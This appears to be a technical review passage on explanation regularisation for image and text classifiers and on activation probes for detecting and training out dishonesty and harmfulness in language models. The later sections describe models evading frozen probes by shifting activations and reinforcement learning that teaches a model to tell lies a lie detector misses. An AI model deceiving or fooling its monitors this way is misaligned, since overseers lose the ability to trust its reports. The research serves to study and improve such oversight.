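Ross and colleagues tested their loss on handwritten digits, adding a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels as a decoy in a random corner of each image. In the training data, the shade of the patch was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 3 had a shade of 180. In the test data, the shades were random. Without the penalty, a small network was right on 99.6% of training images but only 55% of test images. Penalising gradients on the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches.

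In another test, Ross and colleagues combined measurements of flowers with measurements of breast tumours. Each of the 100 examples had 4 flower features and 30 tumour features, and either set was enough to identify the class. The network's average accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower features from the test data. After training with a penalty on the flower features, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

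The penalty also worked when few pictures were marked. On the coloured pictures where ordinary training always led to the corner rule, penalising the corners made the networks learn the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked pictures (5% of the data), or only 50 if every training batch included marked examples. At intermediate penalty strengths, the networks used a mixture of both rules.

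Ross and colleagues propose training a series of networks when nobody knows which parts of the input to mark. They train the first network without a penalty and, for each example, record in a mask every part of the input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest. They then train a new network with a penalty on the masked parts, add the parts with its largest gradients to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

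On the coloured pictures, this procedure found the corner rule, then the top-row rule, then nothing useful. On the decoy digits, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, although some later networks went back to using the patches. The procedure doesn't identify which network is right for good reasons. Ross and colleagues had test data without the shortcut, so they could see which networks did well. A hospital without such data would need a doctor to compare the explanations, and the doctor might miss a subtle shortcut.

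### Why a small gradient does not prove independence

Suppose that a shortcut s is always +1 or −1 in the training data, and the network computes f = tanh(10s). The gradient is

∂f/∂s = 10 · (1 − tanh²(10s))

The gradient of the output with respect to s is about 0.00000008 at both training values, s = +1 and s = −1. Yet flipping s from +1 to −1 changes the output from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly −1. The function is flat at the training points and steep between them, where there are no training data and the penalty does not apply.

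The penalty can even increase the network's reliance on the shortcut. The table shows f = tanh(ks) for several values of the weight k.

| k | Output at s = 1 | Gradient at s = 1 | Change in output when s flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00000008 | 2.00 |

Increasing k from 1 to 10 makes the gradient about five million times smaller but increases the effect of a flip. If the penalty applied directly to f with λ₁ = 1,000, the penalty per example would fall from 176 to almost zero. Weight decay at the strength Ross and colleagues used, λ₂ = 0.0001, would add only 0.01. In this example, the gradient at s = 1 is largest when k is about 0.77. Below that value the penalty pushes k towards 0, which removes the shortcut, but above it the penalty pushes k up. So a penalty that removes the shortcut when applied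 from the start of training, while weights are small, could entrench it in a network that has already learned it.

Using log probabilities does not solve this problem if the flat part lies inside the network, before it computes any probabilities. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. Their experiments show that the penalty often works anyway, so the example shows only that a small gradient is not evidence that the penalty has worked.

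Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, generalise the argument. They consider functions of one relevant and one irrelevant input, drawn from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. They require the slope in the irrelevant direction to be zero at every training point. Changing the irrelevant input can still change the output, and their lower bound on the change in output grows with the change in input. The bound is small only if the function is very smooth, meaning it changes little over long distances. A developer could force a network to be that smooth, for example with strong weight decay, but this would also limit how sharply it responds to relevant inputs.

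The theorem does not cover neural networks, but Heo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small one. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, its decision boundary did not vary with the irrelevant input near each training point, but it still curved with that input overall. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

### Changing the irrelevant parts during training

The remedy that Heo and colleagues propose is to change the irrelevant parts during training and require the same answer. With m equal to 1 on irrelevant parts and 0 elsewhere, the loss for one example is

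loss(x, y) + λ · max loss(x + m·ε, y), over all changes with |εᵢ| ≤ κ

Computing the exact maximum is rarely practical. One version searches for the worst change by following gradients, as in adversarial training, and another calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the loss. A third averages over random noise, which takes less computation.

The changes to the irrelevant input must be large enough to affect the output. In the tanh example, κ = 0.5 lets s move only from 1 to 0.5, where the output is still 0.9999, so the extra loss doesn't detect the model's dependence on s. With κ = 2, s can reach −1 and the loss becomes large. The theory of Heo and colleagues supports this by bounding the remaining dependence by a quantity proportional to C, the largest distance along the irrelevant input from any point to the nearest one where training achieved a low loss. If training achieves a low loss across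 the whole range, C is 0.

Training a model to ignore irrelevant features becomes difficult when there are many of them. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with D irrelevant features that each equal the answer exactly, and one relevant feature that equals the answer plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 0.5 when there are 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 when there are 90. A hospital whose X-rays differ in most of their pixels would have far more than 90 irrelevant features.

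The table gives their results, averaged over three seeds, for the group of test images on which each network did worst. The leaf task was to recognise diseased leaves despite a revealing background. In the skin task, coloured patches appeared only in images of harmless lesions.

| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
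| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The decoy result is consistent with the earlier recovery to 96%, because this decoy was much harder to ignore. It filled half of each picture and switched sides at random. The leaf test is limited because Heo and colleagues had no images from outside the laboratory and replaced the background with an average colour instead.

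Their measurements on the decoy digits show that the penalty can shrink the gradients it targets while the network still depends on the decoy. In the best network with the gradient penalty, the median gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023. In the best network trained with guaranteed limits, it was 6.7, almost 3,000 times larger. Yet the two networks had similar worst-group accuracies, at 46.2% and 47.6%. The penalty had also shrunk the gradients on the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still about a quarter as large as the digit's, compared with a twentieth in the other network. A developer who looked only at the decoy gradient would have badly misjudged how the two networks compared.

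The worst-group figure can also hide a dangerous change. In the skin task, a standard network tends to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. The gradient penalty reduced reliance on this shortcut and raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but it lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. A different decision threshold might recover some of the missed cancers.

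### Guiding the attributions of a text classifier

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, by Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, reports the most thorough test of whether training on attributions changes what a model relies on. They trained a transformer to classify 6,920 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using words that people had marked as evidence. They then tested it on long film reviews, reviews from IMDB, Amazon reviews of films and television, and Yelp reviews of businesses. They repeated every kind of training with 15 random seeds.

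Each guided model learned to match the marks under one of three attribution methods: top-layer attention, attention rollout or gradient times input. Ferreira and colleagues then measured plausibility with all three methods and with others that no model had trained on, including ALTI and DecompX. ALTI estimates how much each word contributes to the output of each attention layer and combines the estimates across layers. DecompX tracks each word's contribution through every component of the network. If a model really relies more on the marked words, these additional methods should show it too.

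The experiments used two kinds of training. Joint training adds the explanation loss to the classification loss with a moderate weight, chosen for good classification. Constrained training minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value that training on explanations alone could reach. In the table, plausibility is the AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, measured on sentences from the original source. The last two columns give F1, a measure of accuracy, on the original source and averaged over four new sources.

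| Guided method | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | F1, original | F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Gradient × input, joint | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
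| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Gradient × input, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Joint guidance of attention raised attention's plausibility from 35.6 to 78.6, but DecompX's stayed at about 58. This is because attention to the marked words changed greatly in the top layer, slightly in the layer below, and hardly at all further down. Positions in the top layer already mix information from many words, so the model can attend to the position of a marked word and still use the others. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as hacking the explanation loss. ALTI's score rose by 5.5 points, so the model's reliance on the marked words may have changed a little, though ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention.

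Rollout and gradient times input are harder to satisfy in this way because they depend on the whole network. Under joint training they barely moved, because the classification loss dominated. When Ferreira and colleagues increased the weight of the explanation loss up to 100, that loss eventually fell to its minimum, but the classification loss rose, so the two aims conflicted on this task.

Constrained guidance of rollout changed what the model relied on. Plausibility rose under every attribution method, for example from 57.5 to 81.3 under DecompX, but average F1 on the new sources fell from 90.1 to 88.1. Constrained guidance of gradient times input lowered F1 more, mainly on the long film reviews, where it fell from 91.0 to 75.8.

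With rollout, F1 fell by 3.3 points on the original source and 2.0 points on the new sources. The model became worse in general, so this result doesn't show that relying on marked words makes a model especially fragile on new sources. Perhaps people mark the most striking words and leave out context that a classifier needs. That explanation fits the gradient-times-input models less well, since they lost 8.1 points on the new sources and only 2.8 on the original one.

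Plausibility also did not help identify the models that would do best on new sources. When Ferreira and colleagues plotted F1 on new reviews against F1 on the original source, plausibility on the original source and plausibility on the new reviews, they found no clear relationship with any of the three. A developer therefore could not have used these scores to choose among the 15 seeds, even with marked words from the new source.

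### Better results without the expected cause

Joint training still slightly improved F1 on new sources, although the models seemed to rely on the marked words no more than before. This result supports the claim that the method helps, but not its supporters' explanation of why. Critics still have to explain why a penalty that the models apparently evade should help at all.

The benefit is small and uncertain. With attention guidance, F1 rose on all four new sources, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. The rise, calculated from the published standard deviations, was 2.4 standard errors for Yelp and less than two for each of the others. Much of the average gain came from fewer bad runs. On the long film reviews, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. A summary table in the paper also marks constrained attention guidance as beneficial, but models trained with it had a lower average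 F1 than unguided models on three of the four sources.

One explanation is that the extra loss acts as a general regulariser, making training more stable regardless of which words are marked. Ross and colleagues note that penalising gradients everywhere, without information about relevance, can improve generalisation by itself. Guiding attention towards randomly chosen words would test this explanation directly. If random words helped as much as marked ones, the human evidence would not be the cause of the improvement.

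Recent work on small language models somewhat supports this explanation. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trained models to sort customers' requests by intent and to match attributions from several sources. One source was integrated gradients from an earlier copy of the same model, trained on the same data. These attributions contain no human judgement about the right evidence, yet with five examples per class, matching them raised accuracy on banking questions from 74.0% to 79.1%, the best result of any method on that dataset.

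### Evidence in favour of guidance

Other studies found larger benefits. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 versions of the explanation loss, combining three attribution methods with six ways of measuring agreement with the marks. None significantly improved accuracy on data like the training data, but many did better on other kinds of data. On long film reviews, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 95.5% with gradient times input and to 96.2% with attention, when agreement was measured by the average absolute difference.

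They also tested the models on contrast sets from earlier studies, in which people had slightly edited examples to change the right answer, such as by turning a positive review negative. A model passes only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right. For film reviews, the pass rate rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with gradient times input. This is better evidence of a useful change than a more plausible attribution map would be, because the model has to respond correctly to changes in meaning.

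The benefit was less consistent for deciding whether one sentence implies another. The best version raised F1 on a new dataset from 46.2 to 55.3, but the pass rate on contrast sets did not improve (16.8% to 16.2%). Some versions did harm; for example, guiding a separately learned attribution method with one of the formulas lowered accuracy on long film reviews to 74.7%. All versions performed about equally on familiar data, so a developer would have had no obvious way to avoid the harmful ones.

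Joshi and colleagues used three seeds for each version, and the unguided models varied so much that the gain of 5.7 points on long film reviews has a standard error of about 4. Ferreira and colleagues later used the same base model, training source and formula with 15 seeds. For gradient times input, the gain on long film reviews was 0.1 points, and for attention it was 2.1 instead of 6.3. The studies chose their settings differently and one reports F1 instead of accuracy, but a few unguided runs that scored poorly by chance probably explain part of the larger gains in the first study.

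Marking images for guidance can take little work. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) guided networks with boxes around objects instead of exact outlines, and tested guidance with as little as 1% of the images marked. When the loss was based on how much attribution fell inside the box, the networks' attributions focused on the objects themselves, even though the boxes also contained background. Attribution to that background could also have satisfied the loss, so the result suggests that guidance can do more than reproduce the marks. This result concerns only attributions, but *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* also cites the work among the evidence that guidance can improve robustness on new images.

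*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* reports some of the largest gains on altered inputs. It uses attributions from a large language model as well as integrated gradients. To get the language model's attributions, the method gives it the list of possible intents, hides words from the request and records how the probability of the right intent changes. With all the banking data, training a model to match a combination of attribution sources raised accuracy on unaltered requests from 92.6% to 93.5%. On requests with misleading keywords from a similar intent, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 85.0%.

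These keywords came from the same attributions that supplied part of the training target, so the test may favour the method. That can't fully explain the improvement, because training on integrated gradients alone also raised accuracy on the misleading requests, to 77.9%. The test shows that guided models resist one kind of deliberate change to the wording, but not how they would handle requests from another bank or in a different style.

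### Training for consistent or concentrated attributions

Some methods need no marks because they train for a general property of the attribution map. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, train for consistency between sources. They blend two images of the same class from different sources, such as two wildlife cameras, and require the blended image's map to match a blend of the two original images' maps. They also penalise the total size of the attributions, because a network could otherwise meet this requirement by spreading its attribution evenly over every image.

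Accuracy on images from a new camera rose from 46.1% to 53.0%, and on a second collection from 77.5% to 79.5%. The accuracies for standard training come from an earlier study, so differences in training may account for some of the gain. The table gives results for the two penalties separately on one part of the second collection. The inconsistency score is the quantity that the consistency penalty reduces, scaled so that standard training has a score of 1.

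| Training | Inconsistency on new images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 74.6% |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.91 | 78.1% |
| Size penalty only | 0.36 | 71.2% |
| Both | 0.77 | 80.2% |

The networks with the best consistency score had the lowest accuracy, so a developer who ranked these four kinds of training by consistency would have chosen the least accurate one. This is an example of Goodhart's law. A size penalty can improve consistency just by shrinking the maps, because small maps differ less from one another.

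Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, train directly for concentrated attributions. Let U be a uniform map, T the map for the right class and W the map for the most likely wrong class, each scaled to add up to 1. Their penalty is

KL(U‖W) − KL(U‖T)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reducing the penalty spreads out the evidence for the wrong class and concentrates the evidence for the right one. Moving the attribution from the heart to the marker leaves the penalty unchanged, as it does the Gini index. A second penalty discourages large changes in the map when an attacker makes tiny changes to the image, and they combine both with adversarial training.

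The combination made attribution maps more stable. On photographs of flowers, the overlap between the most important pixels before and after an attack on the map was 69.5%, compared with 55.9% for adversarial training alone and 8.1% for standard training. Accuracy under an ordinary adversarial attack was 51.5%, versus 41.9% for adversarial training alone. But on the other three datasets, adversarial training alone resisted attacks slightly better.

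Sarkar and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack, and the stability and quality of the attribution maps. None of these measures involves a known shortcut or images from new conditions. A network could reliably concentrate its attribution on a hospital's marker and do well on all of them. The experiment shows that developers can train for stable, concentrated maps, but it does not establish whether such networks are safer at another hospital.

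### Checking what the trained model relies on

After training a model on an attribution score, a developer needs evidence from a measure that the training did not directly optimise, such as a second attribution method. This method should work differently from the one used in training, because similar methods can fail together. For example, gradient times input would be a poor check on an input-gradient penalty, since both are close to zero for tanh(10s). Integrated gradients from a baseline of s = 0 would detect the shortcut, giving it an attribution of 1. For a text model trained with guided attention, the check should cover every layer, as DecompX does.

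The comparison also needs models trained without the penalty, and several seeds for each kind of training, because attribution maps differ between seeds even when the training is the same. If plausibility rises only when measured with the attribution method that was guided in training, the training has probably changed the score more than what the model relies on. If it rises under several kinds of attribution method, as with constrained rollout, what the model relies on has probably changed, but accuracy under new conditions still has to be tested separately.

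Changing the input is a more direct check. The hospital could exchange the markers between X-rays of enlarged and normal hearts and count how often the diagnosis changes. The changes to the markers must be as large as the differences between real hospitals, since slightly changing a marker's brightness could miss the dependence, as the gradient does. If none of 200 independent exchanges changes the diagnosis, the true rate of changed diagnoses is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The hospital should also compare the predicted probabilities before and after each exchange, because a marker can shift them without changing the diagnosis in these images.

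When the two checks disagree, the results from changing the inputs should count for more. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, attribution maps highlighted a watermark even for networks trained on images without watermarks. But exchanging markers tests only whether a network relies on the markers. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions of the image could identify the hospital system, so a network could ignore the marker and still take the same shortcut using other pixels. The hospital would also have to change the borders, contrast and other features that differ between sites, preferably in ways that the training did not include.

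People can also deliberately train a model so that its explanations hide what it relies on. A buyer should therefore run these checks independently of the seller. Even an honest developer can make a check less informative by repeatedly tuning the model to pass it. If the hospital adjusts λ₁ until DecompX or the marker exchange gives a good result, it has selected the network partly for that result, and it needs to test the final network with something nobody used for tuning.

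## Predicting and training a language model's conduct from its activations

The hospital can test whether a network relies on markers by swapping them, but nobody can point to the words in a prompt that make a language model lie. The model may answer a question truthfully and then contradict itself when a user pushes for a different answer. To predict this kind of conduct, researchers often study the model's activations instead of the input. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word).

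### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as dishonesty, from activations. Let h be the list of activations for one token at one layer. A linear probe computes

z = w·h + b and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b to answers that they have labelled as honest or dishonest. If z is positive, which means that p is above 0.5, the probe classifies the token as dishonest.

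Suppose a layer has only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For h = (1, 0.5), z = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and p is 0.73. For h = (0.3, 0.5), z is −0.4 and p is 0.40. Real layers have thousands of activations. To score a whole answer, researchers often average over its tokens or use only the last one.

A probe score usually describes a single answer, but averaging it over a fixed set of prompts gives one number for the whole model, like an explanation score. A bigger difference is that the Gini index is calculated from a formula, while a probe is trained on examples of the conduct it should detect. A probe can therefore be expected to match the labels on answers similar to its training examples, so only a test under new conditions is informative.

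A probe also detects what a model represents, whether or not the model acts on it. For example, a model summarising a novel may represent that a character is lying without lying itself, and a probe for dishonesty could respond to the character's lying as well as to the model's own.

### Predicting conduct

Probes can lose much of their accuracy on a new kind of dishonesty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fitted probes to the activations of the language model Qwen3-14B, using examples of instructed deception. The probes' AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind and 1.00 on a different set of honest and deceptive answers, but only 0.73 on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict their own beliefs. All three figures come from the layer with the best result, so a developer who had to choose the layer in advance might do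 worse.

Researchers can also use a direction in the space of activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Starting from a plain description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, an automatic procedure collects activations with and without the trait and subtracts the averages:

v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without it)

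Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can strengthen such traits without anyone intending it. To check for this, a developer can give the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning and measure how far the average activation has moved along v:

shift = (average h after − average h before)·v / |v|

For example, suppose v = (2, 0) and fine-tuning moves the average from (1.2, 0.5) to (1.8, 2.5). The shift along v is 0.6, and the larger change in the second activation doesn't affect it. This gives one number per model, so it is closer to an explanation score than a probe's output for a single answer is.

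Chen and colleagues found that models with larger shifts showed stronger traits after fine-tuning. A developer would still need to know whether measuring the shift adds anything to simpler checks. If fine-tuning datasets contain different amounts of flattery, reading them might predict the trait just as well. The developer could also question the fine-tuned model directly, so the shift would be most useful for traits that don't show in ordinary answers.

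Researchers can sometimes use activations to predict problems before training starts. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that distinguish the preferred answers in a training dataset from the rejected ones. They used this method to find that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. This one finding shows that the method can work, but not how often its predictions are right.

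### Causal variables and correct answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked which activations still predict whether a model's answer is correct when conditions change. They studied individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether an item's price lay between two limits, which requires comparing the price with each limit.

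Huang and colleagues located such a comparison inside the model by copying part of the activations from one question into another. Suppose the limits are 5 and 10, and the price is 8 in the first question and 12 in the second. If the copied part represents whether the price is below the upper limit, copying it from the second question into the first should change the answer from yes to no. They call a part that works this way a causal variable.

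Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the value of this variable from a new question and copies it into k questions that the model has already answered correctly. It then counts how often the result is the answer that the copied value implies:

score = (number of matching answers) / k

If nine of ten answers match, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model isn't solving the new question in its usual way. Value probing, a method that takes less compute, trains a classifier to recognise the variable's possible values and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

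The table shows the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on the price task, with the familiar wording and after a change of currency.

| Method | Familiar wording | New currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Linear probe, last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Linear probe, causal variable | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
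| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

A developer who compared the methods only on familiar questions would have chosen one of the two linear probes, but both did much worse under changed conditions. On a task about identifying people in a sentence, changing the wording reduced the last-token probe's AUROC from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests under changed conditions, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

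One of the exceptions was the task closest to conduct, which tested whether the model followed an instruction. When the prompts became longer, the model's confidence in its answer had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues note that researchers only partly understand how the model solves this task. For honesty, nobody has a complete list of the internal steps to check.

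These results need not conflict with those from the bracket networks, where some attention patterns predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule even though they made it less likely to. Li and colleagues predicted which of many networks followed a rule, while Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers were right. A feature that doesn't cause the behaviour may predict differences between networks well but a single network's errors poorly. Even some early-layer variables that strongly affected the answer predicted errors badly, probably because the model still computed them correctly when it went wrong later.

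### Training against frozen and updated probes

The main experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used probes to train models as well as to monitor them. The experiments on harmful compliance started with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had not been trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct edited to remove its tendency to refuse. The researchers fitted the first probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset.

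At each training step, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The researchers computed z for each of the T tokens in these answers, then changed the model's weights to reduce

L = (1/T)·Σₜ max(0, 1 + zₜ) + β·KL

A token with z = 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, one with z = −0.4 adds 0.6, and one with z at or below −1 adds nothing. With several probes, the loss sums their contributions. The KL term, weighted by β, keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

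In one version, the researchers kept the probes frozen throughout. In another, they trained the probes further after every change to the model. They used the same labelled answers but recomputed the activations with the changed model.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Harmfulness is measured with StrongREJECT, in which another language model rates from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives. The next table gives this score on 40 further harmful prompts.

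| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Frozen probes failed because training moved the activations for harmful and harmless text in the same direction. Suppose z averages 2 for harmful text and −2 for harmless text. If training lowers every z by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. The probe then classifies everything as harmless, although the two kinds of text are as far apart as before. The text classifiers that met an attention target had similarly reduced their loss while still relying on much the same words.

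Updating the probe moves the boundary along with the activations, so a general shift no longer keeps the loss low. The updated linear probes changed direction by up to about 90 degrees during training. Refitting the probes from scratch after every step gave similar results, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the probe current, not from how it is updated.

The researchers decided when to stop training by measuring harmfulness at each step on a separate set of 100 prompts, rather than by using the probe. They chose the step with the lowest harmfulness score, as long as the model kept at least 95% of its original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The good results therefore depended on direct tests of conduct as well as on the probe.

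### Honesty and side effects

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and tested it on MASK. For example, when asked directly, the original model said that Tyrannosaurus rex had existed. But when a user demanded an article proving that it hadn't, the model wrote one with invented evidence. A model trained against updated probes challenged the premise instead.

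The share of answers without such a contradiction rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because each figure comes from the best of 24 to 30 training steps, and the researchers chose that step using the same 100 prompts they report results on. The standard error for 100 prompts is about 0.05, so luck could explain a noticeable part of the smallest gain but hardly all of the largest.

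The honest answers stayed coherent and on topic, but in the harmfulness runs at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Many were disrupted text, especially from Mistral. In others, the model appeared to comply but gave nothing usable, or took the request in a harmless sense. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a dish that it called a bomb.

All of these count as improvements on a scale that measures how much usable help an answer gives with causing harm. The loss penalises activations that resemble those of harmful text, but it doesn't specify what a good answer is. When asked about driving someone to suicide, one model called it a wonderful topic and then gave advice on supporting a person at risk. A low harmfulness score doesn't show that such an answer is acceptable.

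After training, the researchers fitted new probes to test whether they could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. On MASK, where probes had been weak from the start, it was 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73. This is good evidence that training did not erase the distinction. However, the main figures come from labelled answers in existing datasets. They show that a trained model still represents the difference when it processes such text, but a probe might still miss the model's own lies.

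Models trained against frozen probes were still harmful, and fresh probes worked just as well on them. A developer who had trained against a frozen probe could therefore have discovered that the model was still harmful by fitting a new probe.

A routine update can also undo nearly all of the improvement that probe training makes on harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its standard safety training, only went from 0.11 to 0.12. When a fifth of the conversations were harmful, both models failed, scoring 0.66 and 0.86.

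### Rewarding lies that a detector misses

The loss above sends gradients through the probe, and the optimiser uses them to lower the score directly. Developers can instead use a probe only to label answers. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Cundy and Gleave fitted a linear probe to 5% of the data and used it as a lie detector when labelling the rest.

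They imagined labellers who like a pleasing lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so the simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a model that lies at random earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. With t = 0.57, lying at random would earn 0.29, yet a model trained by reinforcement learning with such a detector lied in 93% of its answers. The model must therefore have learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

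When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. Deception rose abruptly as detection fell, and models were mostly deceptive once the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. At that level, a strong KL penalty could still bring deception close to zero, while a weak one allowed undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The penalty probably helped because the reference model was already fairly honest, and it would help less if the reference model were dishonest.

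Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, kept deception below 25% for realistic detectors. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO gives the model no feedback on answers it generates during training, so some of DPO's advantage may come from optimising the labels less effectively. In line with this, a stronger reward model generally led to more deception under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had found that better reward models allowed better results, but their gold score didn't favour undetected lies.

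Many of the lies that the detector missed still had higher probe scores than true answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more true answers. So even where training had made the detector's classifications misleading, the score still contained some information about whether an answer was a lie.

### Other uses of a frozen probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also trained with DPO. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then used a probe to pick the least and most toxic replies as the better and worse answers of each pair. For comparison, they repeated this with an ordinary text classifier instead of the probe. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

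| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes not used in training | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity remained easier to detect after training against the probe than after training against the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training against the probe favoured keeping the features that separated the model's better answers from its worse ones. But they ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts. The drop from 23% to 14% has a standard error of about 5 points if the two sets of replies are independent, so the improvement is uncertain.

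They also added a frozen probe's score directly to the loss as a penalty while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AUROC of the probe used in training fell slightly, from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, while newly trained probes still reached at least 0.957.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) got a more useful result from reinforcement learning in *Features as Rewards*. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. Two probes found claims in the model's answers and estimated whether they were false. The model then chose to maintain, retract or correct each suspicious claim, and other probes graded its retractions and corrections.

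These grading probes were frozen and read the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model therefore had to change what it wrote to raise its reward, whereas in the failed runs with frozen probes it could shift its own activations instead. The reward also included separate grades for clarity and relevance.

The whole system reduced false claims by 58%, mostly by adding corrections while the model was writing. Of the 58 points, 35 came from the effect of these corrections on the rest of the answer and 13 from the corrected claims themselves. Training alone reduced false claims by 10%. The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

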